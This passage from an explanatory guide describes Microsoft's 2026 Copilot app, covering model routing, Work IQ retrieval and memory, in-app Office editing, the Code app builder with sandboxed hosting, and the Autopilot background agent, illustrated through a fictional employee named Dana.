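- In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), it happened almost every time. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the 3,000 test requests, and all three versions of the router sent practically everything to it. On medical exam questions the router got 39.2% right, when the available models could between them have answered about 83%.
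- The opposite happened in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), where language models decided how costly a method of collaboration each problem needed. The most successful ones chose too little in only 6–11% of cases, but too much in 63–71%. They solved 80–83% of the problems, against 56.3% for the cheapest method, and used roughly 9 to 15 times as many tokens.
- Li and colleagues looked at questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer. Two of the leading routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% of these right, so they usually missed the few models that knew the answer.

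Wang and colleagues found that commercial routers' choices of model were at most weakly related to how difficult the question was. On a scale where 1 would mean that harder questions always went to stronger models and 0 would mean no connection, no router scored above 0.20, and Azure's scored 0.10 and 0.18.

The formula is part of the reason. A strong model has its greatest advantage on moderately hard questions. Both models will probably fail on the hardest ones, so paying for the strong one gains little. Suppose Dana's small model had a 5% chance of success and the large one 20%. At the costs in the table above, the small model would score 0.02 and the large one −0.12. In Wang and colleagues' data, using the strong model for the second-hardest fifth of questions gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than using it for the hardest fifth.

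The formula also favours short answers, because the strong model costs less when it has less to write. This could be a problem for a product like Cowork, whose tasks are long by design.

None of these studies tested Auto. Wang and colleagues used single questions, whereas Cowork can reconsider its choice at every step, and they gathered their data before Microsoft released its decision models. Auto may well do better than the Azure router, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that an automatic choice will recognise a hard request. Microsoft would need to publish tests on real Cowork tasks to show that Auto does.

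### The models on offer and who can choose

Users who don't want to leave the choice to Auto can select a model from OpenAI or Anthropic themselves, if their organisation allows it. Microsoft has added new models from both companies within days or weeks of one another. The dates below come mainly from the roadmap page on which Microsoft lists its announcements:

| Added to Copilot in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
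|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The page doesn't record when Microsoft withdrew models, only when it added them, so some of the older ones may no longer be available. If Wang and colleagues are right that a good selection of models matters more than clever routing, these additions may improve Copilot's results more than changes to Auto would.

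Microsoft's own models play a smaller part. In Cowork, the clearest role for one so far is to choose the level of effort for other companies' models. In June the company promised Cowork 1, a model trained to do everyday Cowork tasks at a substantially lower cost, "in the coming weeks", but the roadmap page lists no release of it through the November announcements. Parekh's diagram of Copilot's router shows some tasks going to Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, but doesn't specify which. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June that, outside the app, Microsoft was making its MAI-Code-1-Flash model the default in the automatic picker for individual users of GitHub Copilot.

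Users can also set that effort themselves. Cowork has five levels: Light, Medium (the default), High, Extra High and Max. It keeps the user's choice for later tasks. For Dana's competitive analysis, High might be sensible if she doubts that Auto will detect how much work it involves. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models also have a Fast mode for urgent, difficult work.

Subagents and the automatic setting of effort were still limited to Frontier at the end of November, according to Microsoft's monthly summary (2026). Other Cowork customers therefore have to use the default effort level or choose one themselves.

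Cowork is off until administrators enable it, and they decide which employees may use it and which models, plugins and skills are available. When Cowork entered Frontier in the spring, administrators also had to approve Anthropic as a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. The version of Cowork that Microsoft released for American government agencies in November uses only OpenAI's models, hosted in a separate government cloud.

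## Finding workplace information and editing files

Whichever model Auto picks, it was not trained on information about Dana's customers or what her colleagues decided last week, so Copilot has to find that information in the company's records and send it to the model with the request. It does this with a system called Work IQ. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026), every part of the Copilot app uses Work IQ. Developers can also connect their own agents to it, and business customers of ChatGPT can use it through a plugin.

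Microsoft explains Work IQ's search mainly to developers, but the explanation is also a good guide to the app. *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* describes an interface that returns the content Copilot would use to answer a question, before Copilot turns it into a reply.

### From a request to an answer with sources

Suppose Dana, whose company sells towels to hotels, asks Copilot what one hotel chain complained about last month. To answer, Work IQ can search her email, files, meetings and Teams messages, information about her colleagues, and any outside systems her employer has connected. In *Work IQ*, Pialorsi (2026) described a search tool that covers all of these by default, though a developer can limit it to a single site, mailbox or folder.

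Much of the search uses a semantic index, a catalogue of the organisation's content that Microsoft prepares in advance. Microsoft designed it to match by meaning as well as keyword, so a search for "complaints" can find an email that only mentions that the towels came late. Some outside systems aren't in the index, so Microsoft offers "federated connectors" that read their data live when someone asks. These suit information that changes quickly or that a company doesn't want to copy.

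Work IQ runs every request on behalf of a specific user and reaches only what that user is allowed to see, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*. If Dana can't open the finance director's mailbox, her search won't return emails from it. Microsoft enforces this limit outside the language model, which is sensible because a model can't reveal a passage it never received, however someone words the question.

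Next, specialised models inside Work IQ package the relevant material from the results so that the main model has less text to process, and the software strips out message identifiers and similar codes. According to Pialorsi, the search tool returns a text with citations for the model to work from, along with a record of each source. The record can include a link and the file's sensitivity label, such as "Confidential".

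Microsoft's documentation doesn't fully explain how Work IQ decides which passages are relevant. It mentions how often people work together and which projects are important, but not how much weight each signal gets.

Finally, the main model writes the answer and keeps the citations, so Dana can open the email about the late towels. She should read it if the answer matters, because the model may have misread the email, or the email may be wrong.

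### Why access to everything is not enough

Microsoft 365 holds 19.5 exabytes of data for its customers, who send and receive 90 billion emails a week. Spataro argued that giving a model access to all this "isn't enough", because the hard part is identifying what matters for the task.

Rough arithmetic supports him. If Dana has 2,000 emails that mention the hotel chain, at 300 tokens each, the model would have to read 600,000 tokens to answer one question. Ten well-chosen passages of 200 tokens each would total only 2,000. Using all the emails would cost far more and include more old quotations, cancelled orders and messages about other hotels that the model could mistake for the answer.

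Microsoft's figures suggest that Work IQ is quite selective. *The End of Starting Over* (2026) reports that Work IQ is used for about 35,000 queries a minute that draw on workplace data, and Microsoft says Copilot can reason over 300,000 items a minute. If both numbers describe the same activity, which Microsoft doesn't state, an average query uses about nine items.

Choosing only a few passages doesn't help if they are out of date or contradict one another. *Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't* (Nopanen, 2026) describes an imaginary management meeting at which the sales director reports quarterly revenue of 14.2 million and finance reports 13.6 million. A regional manager has a third figure from a spreadsheet updated "last week, I think". When someone asks the company's AI agent, it confidently gives a fourth.

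Nopanen's solution is for the agent to use the same agreed definition of revenue as the finance reports. Somebody in the company has to write that definition and keep it current. A better model wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would stricter permissions, since everyone at the meeting may be entitled to see every file. Microsoft is also working on signals to help agents judge where data came from and how far to trust it, but these were still in development in November.

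### What Microsoft has measured

According to Enterprise DNA, Microsoft says Work IQ is twice as fast as traditional Microsoft 365 APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data, and uses 80% fewer tokens to retrieve the same context. Microsoft ran the tests itself, and the token figure comes from coding agents, so it may not apply to someone preparing for a meeting.

The 80% cut in the agent's token use will probably reduce developers' total bills by less than 80%. Microsoft achieves the cut partly by moving processing from the agent into Work IQ, where other models do the reading, and it charges developers for using Work IQ.

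Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which an employee put 13 questions to Work IQ in two ways. In one, every question went to "ask", which hands the job to another agent and returns a finished answer. In the other, a small decision model first chose between "ask" and two more direct tools, "fetch" and "retrieve". With the decision model, the median time fell from 22.3 seconds to 5.6, and 12 of the 13 questions were answered faster. The result is believable, since many questions don't need the slowest tool, but 13 questions is a very small sample and the test measured speed.

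None of these figures measures whether the answers are right. Spataro claimed that Work IQ gives "accurate, efficient answers that traditional APIs can't match", but he gave no numbers to support this. Testing the claim would require asking the same model workplace questions with known answers, once with Work IQ and once with an ordinary search, and counting the mistakes. Relevant documents that the search missed should count too, because users are unlikely to notice they are missing.

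### Today, Workspaces and Projects

Several features of the app use Work IQ before the user asks anything. One is Today, a view inside Home that Spataro called a "command center" across mail, calendar and Teams. It should save people from checking each separately in the morning. But the overview is selective, so it may leave out an important email that is still in the inbox.

Frontier customers also see suggested tasks under the text box. Microsoft's examples are preparing for tomorrow's customer call and replying to a thread that is waiting for the user. Clicking a suggestion starts Cowork immediately, so it's worth reading the suggestion first.

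Copilot Workspaces, which developed from Copilot Notebooks, are shared areas where a team and Copilot work together over a longer period. Copilot can suggest a relevant Workspace and point out recent changes, unresolved questions and actions that need attention. These additions reached Frontier in November, and Microsoft planned to release them worldwide in December. At the time of Ignite, Office Watch still listed Workspaces among the features that needed Frontier, an extra licence or both.

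A Project keeps the chats, tasks, files and instructions on one topic together so that a user doesn't have to explain everything again. The files its tasks produce appear in a single list. Projects are easy to confuse with Workspaces, which Microsoft presents as places for teams. Projects came to Cowork in October and began rolling out to Chat in November.

To add to the confusion, Microsoft's developer documentation uses "workspaces" for something else, the storage where agents keep unfinished work inside the tenant.

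### What Copilot remembers

Work IQ also provides Copilot's memory. Microsoft distinguishes memory, which is about the user, from context, which is about the task. When someone makes a presentation, memory might provide their preferred tone and layout, while context might provide the latest project updates.

Microsoft has added to the memory in stages since July 2025, and some of it now builds up without the user asking:

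| What Copilot keeps | How it gets there | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions about how the user works and wants replies | The user writes them | Review, change or clear them |
| Saved memories | The user asks Copilot to remember something | Review, change or clear them |
| Insights from past chats | Copilot infers them | Turn personalisation off |
| Ways of working in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other apps | Copilot infers them as the user creates and edits | Turn personalisation off |
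| Workspace details, preferences, recurring instructions, decisions and tasks | Copilot retains them from work in the Workspace | Have Copilot list what it has saved |

The controls are under "Personalization" in Copilot's settings. The enhanced version is on by default, but employers can switch it off for everyone or for chosen groups.

Microsoft says users can review and clear their saved memories and custom instructions, but it doesn't say they can do the same for each inference Copilot draws from their chats. Turning personalisation off because of one mistaken inference would also disable the rest of it. At Ignite, Microsoft promised to show users more about how memory affects responses, which may help.

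Workspace memory stores information for a space that several people use. Microsoft's November summary shows Copilot listing saved preferences, key decisions and tasks, but doesn't cover how to delete an entry or whether one colleague's preferences affect the replies another receives. The feature was due for worldwide release in December.

### Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the app

Copilot could draft a document before the autumn, but with Office in Copilot the user can also finish it in the same window. Microsoft's *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app* gives the example of turning research notes into a launch brief. Copilot creates a Word document and opens it beside the conversation. The user can then type "Make the opening more direct", or click into the document and rewrite the opening by hand.

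The same applies to Excel workbooks and PowerPoint presentations. Colleagues can comment and edit at the same time, and everyone sees the changes as they happen. The app also has a Library of recent files, including those made in the ordinary Office apps, so a user can open last month's budget and keep working on it with Copilot.

Both sets of apps work on the same file, stored in OneDrive. If Dana changes a price in the Copilot app, her manager sees the new price when he later opens the workbook in Excel. The workbook keeps its formatting, comments, sharing permissions, version history and any security label.

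*Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Microsoft's September promise of "no stray versions". The promise fairly describes how Copilot handles a file it has open, but Copilot can't do much about copies people have already emailed to one another or saved under new names.

The editor is probably of little use on a phone. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it would remove Office file editing from the mobile Copilot app and send people to the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint apps. It has since added a note about Home to the same support page but has left the instruction to use the separate apps in place.

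Depending on one company's online services for so much work also raises the question of reliability. Nadella apologised for an outage as Microsoft launched Office in Copilot at Ignite, saying, "I know we have work to do" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*).

### Preparing for a customer meeting

Dana is meeting the hotel chain's buyer on Thursday to agree next year's order. She needs to know about any open complaints, the discount her company has offered and the total price. The complaints are in emails, her manager approved the discount in a Teams chat, and the prices are in a spreadsheet. She asks Copilot for a one-page brief in Word.

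If all goes well, Work IQ finds two emails about a late delivery, the chat approving a 5% discount, and the current spreadsheet, which lists 20,000 towels at $4.40 each. Copilot works out a total of $88,000, or $83,600 after the discount, and cites its sources. The brief opens beside the conversation. Dana shortens it, and her manager adds a comment in the same file.

But suppose a colleague saved a copy of the spreadsheet in September, when towels cost $4.00. The two files are almost identical, so a search by meaning may not rank the right one first. The dates can also be misleading if somebody opened and saved the old copy last week. If Copilot uses the September price, the total after the discount is $76,000, which is $7,600 too low. The citation will reveal the mistake only if Dana notices which spreadsheet it links to. She would do better to open the current spreadsheet from the Library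 herself and tell Copilot to use it.

A file that too many people can open causes a different problem. Suppose someone in finance wrote a memo giving $3.70 as the lowest price the company would accept, and stored it in a folder open to all staff. Dana doesn't know the memo exists, but Work IQ may well find it, because it is highly relevant and she has permission to read it. The filter is working correctly, but the folder's permissions are too broad. If the figure ends up in the brief and Dana forwards the brief to the buyer, she reveals her company's negotiating position. A "Confidential" label on the memo might have warned her.

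The buyer's most serious complaint went to a colleague who is now on leave. Dana can't open that mailbox, so Work IQ correctly leaves the message out. Her brief lists two complaints about late delivery and looks complete. Checking every source it cites won't reveal the third complaint. Unless she asks the people who deal with the hotel chain, she will probably hear about it from the buyer.

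## Code: building and hosting small applications

With Code, the user describes a tool in ordinary language, and Copilot writes the program. Code is meant for jobs such as showing Dana's team every open hotel order, with its promised date and the person responsible. Somebody would have to rewrite a document every day to keep that list current, whereas a brief like Dana's is no longer needed after the meeting.

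Code builds small applications. A widget is a panel that stays on the desktop and shows a few figures. A dashboard lets people explore data and test what would happen if the numbers changed. Code can also make trackers, calculators, automations that reduce a monthly routine to a few clicks, and internal web applications that colleagues can open. In the September announcement, which Gibson reprinted, Spataro called such tools an addition to the document, the spreadsheet and the slide deck, and wrote that building them was becoming "as basic a skill as writing a memo".

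Code is intended for office workers who don't program. rquickenden (2026) noted in *Code in Microsoft 365 Copilot is here* that they need neither coding skills nor a GitHub account, and that Code runs on Windows, Macs and the web. Lamanna had already predicted, in a VentureBeat interview about an earlier tool, that every office worker would create apps as they now analyse data. Microsoft hasn't published figures on how many office workers create apps.

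As of early December 2026, Code is still in preview, and most office workers can't try it. The Frontier program began to receive it on 21 October, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Code*, about three weeks later than planned. The preview that Giret reported was for volunteer testers, and Microsoft had not announced general availability by 5 December.

### From a description to a working tracker

Suppose Dana asks for a tracker of open hotel orders that shows which are late. Copilot first asks her questions, such as who is allowed to change a promised date. It also uses Work IQ to look for requirements she left out, and may find the team's order spreadsheet and a few emails about delays.

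Lamanna considered this Microsoft's advantage over rival app builders. If someone asks for an app for "Project Spartan", he argued, other companies' tools lack information about the project, while Copilot can find it in the user's emails and documents. That is plausible for anything people have written down. If the whole team knows a rule but nobody has recorded it, the program will include it only if Copilot asks about it or Dana mentions it.

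Copilot then chooses to build a shared web application, because Dana's colleagues will have to update their own orders. A widget would be enough if only Dana needed the information. Copilot writes the code and runs it in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the code can reach. If the new program tries to delete files it shouldn't, the damage should be confined to the sandbox.

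Most teams at Microsoft give every agent session its own sandbox, according to *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Nikoletich and Sanderson, 2026). Users have to wait for the sandbox to start, and the cost grows with the number of sessions, so Microsoft's November toolkit lets developers skip the sandbox for agents that don't need one. Agents that run untrusted code still need one, and untrusted code surely includes code that a model has just written for someone who can't read it.

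Dana sees the tracker in a live preview and corrects it by telling Copilot what to change. She can also edit the code herself, but she never has to. For example, the preview might list 40 open orders and mark four as late. Dana notices that a hotel that has received only half its towels is missing from the late list, because Copilot treated any order with a delivery date as complete. She explains that a partial delivery doesn't complete an order, Copilot changes the program, and the number of late orders rises to six.

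Running the program in the sandbox could not have revealed this mistake, because the program ran exactly as written. Dana noticed it because she remembered one hotel. She would have missed the sixth order, at a hotel she doesn't deal with, if the first had not led her to the rule.

She can keep the finished tracker on her own computer and refresh it when she needs to, or publish it for the team.

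### Where the tracker runs and who can open it

Publishing a web application normally means finding a server, setting up sign-in, connecting the data and keeping everything running. Copilot Managed Runtime takes over that work. Copilot builds apps meant for sharing on Managed Runtime from the start, so Dana has nothing further to install. The app runs in her employer's tenant, on infrastructure that Microsoft operates. Making and using the app both consume Copilot Credits, Microsoft's units for usage-based billing (jcgonzalezmartin, 2026, *Microsoft 365*).

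Colleagues sign in with their work accounts. According to Microsoft, anyone in the organisation who has permission to access the underlying data can use the app. Publishing the tracker therefore shouldn't let warehouse staff read a price list they couldn't open before. But Microsoft doesn't explain in the post what happens if the tracker combines delivery dates with prices. Those staff might see only the dates, or they might not be able to use the tracker at all. Dana could avoid the problem by leaving the prices out.

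The notes and status updates that people type into the tracker are new data with no existing permissions to inherit, so somebody has to decide who may read and change them, wherever the app stores them. An app can keep these records in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists, or in Dataverse, its database for business applications. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* also lists Microsoft Fabric as an option, which is still in preview.

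Managed Runtime keeps the code in Git, a system that records each version of a program. Dana can work on a new version while her colleagues keep using the old one, and release it when it is ready. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows* describes building, previewing and deploying as separate steps. Separating them protects the team from half-finished changes, although Dana may be the only person who looks at the preview.

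Administrators get a list of all published apps, an activity log, and policies that control which data sources and outside services an app may use.

Managed Runtime became generally available before Code did, which is less odd given that the hosting service also accepts apps from Cowork, GitHub Copilot and other companies' tools, including the AI agent Manus. *Copilot as a platform* (Niiranen, 2026) describes hosting business apps, wherever people build them, as Microsoft's "real agenda". Niiranen, a consultant who had considered Microsoft's earlier App Builder little more than a demonstration, thought the company had built "something sensible" underneath this time.

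### What stays separate from GitHub Copilot

Herrera's May report listed GitHub Copilot among the tools that would join the app. The app instead gained Code, which shares GitHub Copilot's harness, the software around the model. On 28 October, Microsoft (2026) renamed the GitHub Copilot harness the Microsoft Copilot harness to reflect its use across the company's products.

Sharing the harness may improve results considerably. In Microsoft's internal tests of agents built with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, switching from the standard harness to this one raised the share of tasks passed by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and 22.1 points with an Anthropic model. When a tool failed, agents on the new harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84–91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% on the old one. Changing the model made little difference. The results suggest why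 Microsoft wanted one harness everywhere, although the tests didn't cover Code and compared two of Microsoft's own products.

The products built on the harness remain apart:

| | Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | An office worker with a problem to solve | A professional software developer |
| Usual starting point | A description and workplace information | An existing body of code |
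| Where people use it | The Copilot app | A code editor, a command line or GitHub Copilot's own desktop app |
| How they check the work | By trying the live preview, with the code available | By reading changes to the code and running tests |

GitHub Copilot gained a desktop app in 2026, which gives developers more reason to stay outside the super app. *Get started with the GitHub Copilot app* (Wahlin, 2026) describes a single window for running coding agents, following their progress and reviewing what they write. Using it requires a GitHub Copilot plan or an account with another model provider. A developer who also writes reports in Word therefore still has two Copilots, with separate apps and plans.

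If Dana's tracker becomes more than she can manage, she can connect it to a repository, GitHub's shared store for a project's code, and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that engineers can review before accepting. The engineers can then work on it with their usual tools.

Even people who don't program have more than one way to make an app with Microsoft's tools. Cowork gained an app-building skill in preview in September, and Copilot Studio followed. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that people can start an app in Cowork and continue it in Copilot Studio. Microsoft has also said that Copilot will eventually send suitable requests to Code automatically, so users would have to choose between tools less often.

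### Software that nobody has reviewed

Dana can't read the tracker's source code, and Code doesn't require anyone else to read it. If Lamanna is right about every office worker, a large company could soon have thousands of such programs, many of them doing nearly the same thing.

A program that works can still be insecure. Suppose the tracker should show each person only their own notes. A badly written version could send everyone's notes to every colleague's browser and hide most of them on screen. Dana would see nothing wrong in the preview, and she wouldn't know how to look for the flaw in the code.

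Microsoft's post introducing Code includes no figures on how often the programs contain flaws like this. Microsoft writes that a project may need quality reviews and security controls once it grows into a broader effort, but a program can have a security flaw from its first day, when only a small team uses it.

Microsoft thinks the platform should provide the protection that the maker can't. Cunningham (2026) wrote in *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio* that generating an application is "only part of the equation", and that the application also has to run securely under the IT department's control. For apps made in Cowork and Copilot Studio, Microsoft gives each maker an isolated personal environment with secure default settings, and applies the organisation's policies when the app is created.

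This protects well against outsiders. A flaw in a public website can expose its data to anyone, but a stranger can't sign in to Dana's tracker. Colleagues could still find one another's hidden notes, though that is a smaller leak. Code also improves on what people do now. Without it, Dana would probably email a spreadsheet around or build the tracker on an outside service, and her employer might not know that either existed.

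The answer is much weaker on mistakes like the missing late orders. Sign-in and activity logs don't record whether a program counts half a delivery as a whole one. A professional reviewer might notice, but the handover to GitHub is optional, and the person who has to judge when a project needs it can't read the code. The administrators' list covers published apps, so it won't help with a faulty tracker that someone keeps on a laptop and uses to make decisions.

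A company could reasonably let people build whatever apps they like for their own use, but require a review before an app handles payments, personal data or anything else where an unnoticed error would do serious harm.

### When the author leaves

Even a correct program needs upkeep, because somebody may rename a column in the order spreadsheet or the company may change its rule for what counts as late. Microsoft writes that growing projects often need ongoing maintenance, and it offers to hand them over to GitHub. A small tracker may never move there, so Dana has to maintain it, but can ask Copilot for each change without reading the code.

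Her successor may not need to read the code either, if Copilot can make the changes, but they would need to know what the tracker is supposed to do, including the rule about partial deliveries. If Dana explained that only in a conversation with Copilot, it may be hard to recover.

If she leaves, a tracker stored on her laptop will probably be deleted when the company wipes the machine. A published tracker doesn't depend on the laptop, and administrators can see it in their list, but Microsoft's post introducing Code doesn't cover who would take it over. The closest precedent is how Microsoft handles agents. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (Microsoft, 2025) announced tools for finding agents whose creators had left and for blocking or deleting them. Administrators can now also transfer a shared agent to a new owner, who receives full editing rights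 and the files the previous owner uploaded (Microsoft, 2025).

Similar controls for apps would let Dana's manager take over the tracker, if someone is willing to maintain it. The data may be a more immediate problem. If the tracker reads a spreadsheet in Dana's OneDrive, it could stop working when the company closes her account, so it would be safer to move the file to a shared team site before her last day.

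## Autopilot, the agent that keeps working

Dana's tracker can show that six hotel orders are late, but somebody still has to look at it, ask the warehouse what happened and write to the hotels. Microsoft designed Autopilot for this kind of follow-up. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and it works towards the goal in the background for days or weeks, taking on new work without being asked again.

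Herrera listed the jobs Microsoft had in mind in September: project updates, tracking decisions and deadlines, reminding colleagues of their commitments, gathering material before meetings and contacting partners. Nearly all of this is coordination, which takes up a lot of office time without producing a document.

### A goal instead of a request

rquickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot*, distinguished Autopilot from Chat and Cowork by what the user hands over:

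| | Chat | Cowork | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | A question or small request | A whole task | A goal or an ongoing responsibility |
| What starts the work | The user's message | A request, a schedule or a matching message | Anything Autopilot notices that bears on the goal |
| How long it lasts | Until the reply | Until the result is ready | Days or weeks |

The gap between Cowork and Autopilot is narrower than Microsoft's descriptions suggest. Cowork also runs in the cloud and doesn't always need a new request. But with Cowork, Dana has to define both the task and the trigger. If she wants it to react to late deliveries, she has to predict how the warehouse will announce them. With Autopilot, she describes the outcome she wants, and it works out which messages matter and what to do about them. This helps most when she can't foresee what will happen, but because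 Autopilot makes these decisions, its actions are also harder to predict.

### From OpenClaw to Scout

Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent from outside Microsoft that people can run on their own machines, according to a GeekWire report cited in *Microsoft’s new Copilot app adds coding and an always-on Autopilot agent* (Constantin, 2026). OpenClaw runs continuously, remembers what it has learned and acts for its owner without waiting for a prompt.

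Microsoft (2026) announced the result on 2 June under the name Scout. At the time, "Autopilots" was Microsoft's name for a category of always-on agents, and Scout was the first of them. By September Microsoft had renamed the product Autopilot, the internal name in Herrera's May report. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* reported that Nadella described the category as "enterprise-grade Claws".

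Scout used OpenClaw's technology directly. Microsoft added the safeguards a company would need before letting such an agent use its data, including a separate identity for each agent, protection for the agent's passwords and other credentials, and limits on what the agent could access. Microsoft also contributed code to OpenClaw so that other organisations could check whether their installations met their security rules.

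Autopilot's basic design is still recognisably OpenClaw's, but it is unclear how much of the code remains. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes the parts of the product without mentioning OpenClaw. rquickenden considered Autopilot and OpenClaw fundamentally different, because Microsoft had built Autopilot around corporate identity and permissions instead of taking a highly autonomous agent and then working out how to secure it. That contrast is too strong, because Microsoft said in June that it had built Scout by taking an open-source agent and adding the controls that made it safe for organisations.

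OpenClaw is also moving towards companies. Its enterprise version, which adds auditing and security boundaries, was still early software for internal pilots in November.

Scout drew some criticism, and within days of the announcement Nadella denied that Microsoft wanted to use it to make people addicted to AI, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Nadella claps back at claims Microsoft wants AI‑dependent users*. Dependence seems a more realistic worry than addiction, since Scout is meant to work while its user does something else. Someone who has let an agent track every commitment for a year may find it hard to go back to tracking them alone.

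### From the laptop to the cloud

Microsoft described Scout as working across the cloud, the desktop and the web, but the version customers could try was a program they installed on their computers. *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (rquickenden, 2026) summarized it as AI running on the local machine. Users talked to Scout in Teams, and the desktop program let it use their browser, local files and other tools.

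An agent on a laptop can use whatever the laptop can, but it can't do much there while the machine is off. It also works alongside the user's files and programs. Cloud Wars reported that at Build, Nadella presented ways for Windows to contain such agents and called this "pretty critical" for companies that want to run many of them on desktops.

Autopilot has its own computing capacity in the cloud, so it keeps working after its user turns off their laptop. Administrators can restrict it to the cloud or also let it run sessions on computers their organization manages.

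### The parts of an Autopilot

**Identity.** Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's directory and in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Microsoft keeps these identities separate from those of people and ordinary apps. If Dana's Autopilot changes a delivery date at three in the morning, the company can check the records to see that the agent made the change and on whose authority. If the agent had used Dana's account, it would be hard to tell which of them had made the change.

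A separate identity also lets colleagues deal with the agent directly. They can mention it in a Teams conversation, and it can draft a document setting out a decision and book a call for the group. But if a colleague asks Dana's Autopilot why an order is late, the answer may be in an email that only Dana can read. Microsoft promises that Autopilot respects the permissions an organisation sets, but doesn't explain in its introduction whose permissions apply in a shared conversation.

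Some business systems have a website for people but no connection that an agent can use. Autopilot can work with these by operating a browser on a cloud computer, which Microsoft calls a Remote Computer. Cowork's browser work depends on the user's own machine, which is one of the clearer practical differences between the two.

**Memory.** Autopilot carries what it learns about its user's priorities, preferences and habits from one project to the next. Without this, Dana would have to explain every morning of a several-week goal which hotels matter most and what she agreed with them last week. TechRadar reported in June that users would have full control over their Autopilot's context and memory. That would be more control than Copilot's general memory offers over what it infers from chats.

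A wrong memory can do more damage in Autopilot than in Chat. If Copilot's memory wrongly says that a hotel accepts substitute towels, Dana may see the mistake in the next Chat reply, but Autopilot could act on it for weeks before she finds it.

Constantin's article lists a workspace alongside identity and memory. This is probably where the agent stores unfinished work, such as a half-written letter, rather than one of the shared Copilot Workspaces. Memory would hold information such as how the letter's recipient likes to be addressed.

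**Plugins and skills.** Plugins connect Autopilot to Work IQ, other agents, and business services from Microsoft and other companies. Skills let it produce things such as Word documents, Excel workbooks or Figma designs. An Autopilot with few plugins may detect that an order is late but only be able to tell Dana.

### From a goal to a report

To set up an Autopilot, Dana chooses its name and appearance in the Copilot app and picks from suggested goals. She can also describe goals and routines in her own words. Microsoft's examples include a goal of keeping a procurement process on track and a routine of sending a daily email on the status of a product launch. The routine is easier to check because Dana can see whether the email arrived.

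Say Dana's goal is to keep hotels informed about late orders. Autopilot maps her commitments, the people she works with and her working patterns, then proposes a plan. It might suggest checking the order tracker every morning, watching for messages from the warehouse, drafting a note to the hotel when a delivery slips and sending Dana a summary on Fridays. Autopilot starts work only after she approves the plan.

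From then on, Autopilot watches for new events. On Tuesday, someone at the warehouse writes that 300 towels will be two days late. Autopilot connects the message with an order, looks up what Dana promised the hotel and drafts an apology. It does all this in the ordinary agent loop, which runs inside a much slower loop that may be idle for days until something happens.

Sometimes Autopilot needs a decision from Dana. For example, the warehouse could send half the towels on time for an extra $90, or all of them on Thursday for no extra charge. Autopilot is meant to flag such questions and lay out the options, as it does in Microsoft's examples of a delivery approval and a purchase order with a deadline. After Dana answers, it continues the work and includes the outcome in Friday's summary.

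She approves the plan before any of these events happen, so her approval covers less than it seems to. Under the plan, Autopilot writes to the hotel when a delivery is late, but the plan may not specify whether a two-hour delay counts, or whether the hotel chain's buyer should hear about every delay at every hotel. Much therefore depends on when Autopilot asks her.

In principle, an agent should ask when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the interruption:

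q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption costs Dana $1 worth of time. If an email to a hotel has a 5% chance of being wrong and the likely loss is $200, the expected cost is $10, so Autopilot should ask first. If a private note to Dana has the same chance of error but a loss of only $5, the expected cost is 25 cents, so Autopilot should just write it. But the agent has to estimate q and L itself, and it will often underestimate q when it has misunderstood the situation. Microsoft hasn't said that Autopilot uses a rule like this. Its announcement of Scout described a simpler safeguard, in which sensitive actions could require a person's approval regardless of the agent's own estimate of the risk.

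### An expense report, step by step

Microsoft's demonstration includes a job that most office workers will recognise. Autopilot builds an expense report from receipts in the user's inbox, enters it in a web app and checks with the user before submitting it. If Dana has just come back from visiting the hotel chain, it could go like this:

1. Autopilot searches her inbox and finds receipts for a train ticket ($64), a hotel room ($180) and a dinner ($46).
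2. It takes the date, the amount and the type of expense from each receipt and assembles a report totalling $290.
3. It opens the company's expense app in a browser on the Remote Computer and fills in a line for each item, as Dana would have done.
4. Before pressing the submit button, it stops and checks with her.
5. She corrects anything that is wrong and approves, and Autopilot submits the report.

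The check comes at a sensible point, because until then Autopilot has only filled in a form, and Dana can change or delete the entries without affecting anyone else. After submission, the report goes to her manager or the finance department, and she has to explain any mistake to them to correct it.

The check works only if Dana notices Autopilot's mistakes. Hotels often send a booking confirmation and then a final bill. If Autopilot treats the two as separate expenses, the total becomes $470, and she will probably notice because she remembers roughly what the trip cost. She might not notice if it lists the dinner as client entertainment when she ate alone. And if she paid for a taxi and got a paper receipt, her inbox will have no record of it. The form will look complete, and she won't be reimbursed unless she remembers the taxi.

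Filling in web forms is also fragile because the forms can change. If a redesign adds a box for tax, the agent has to interpret it correctly. A direct connection between the two systems would be more reliable, but many small internal systems will never have one built.

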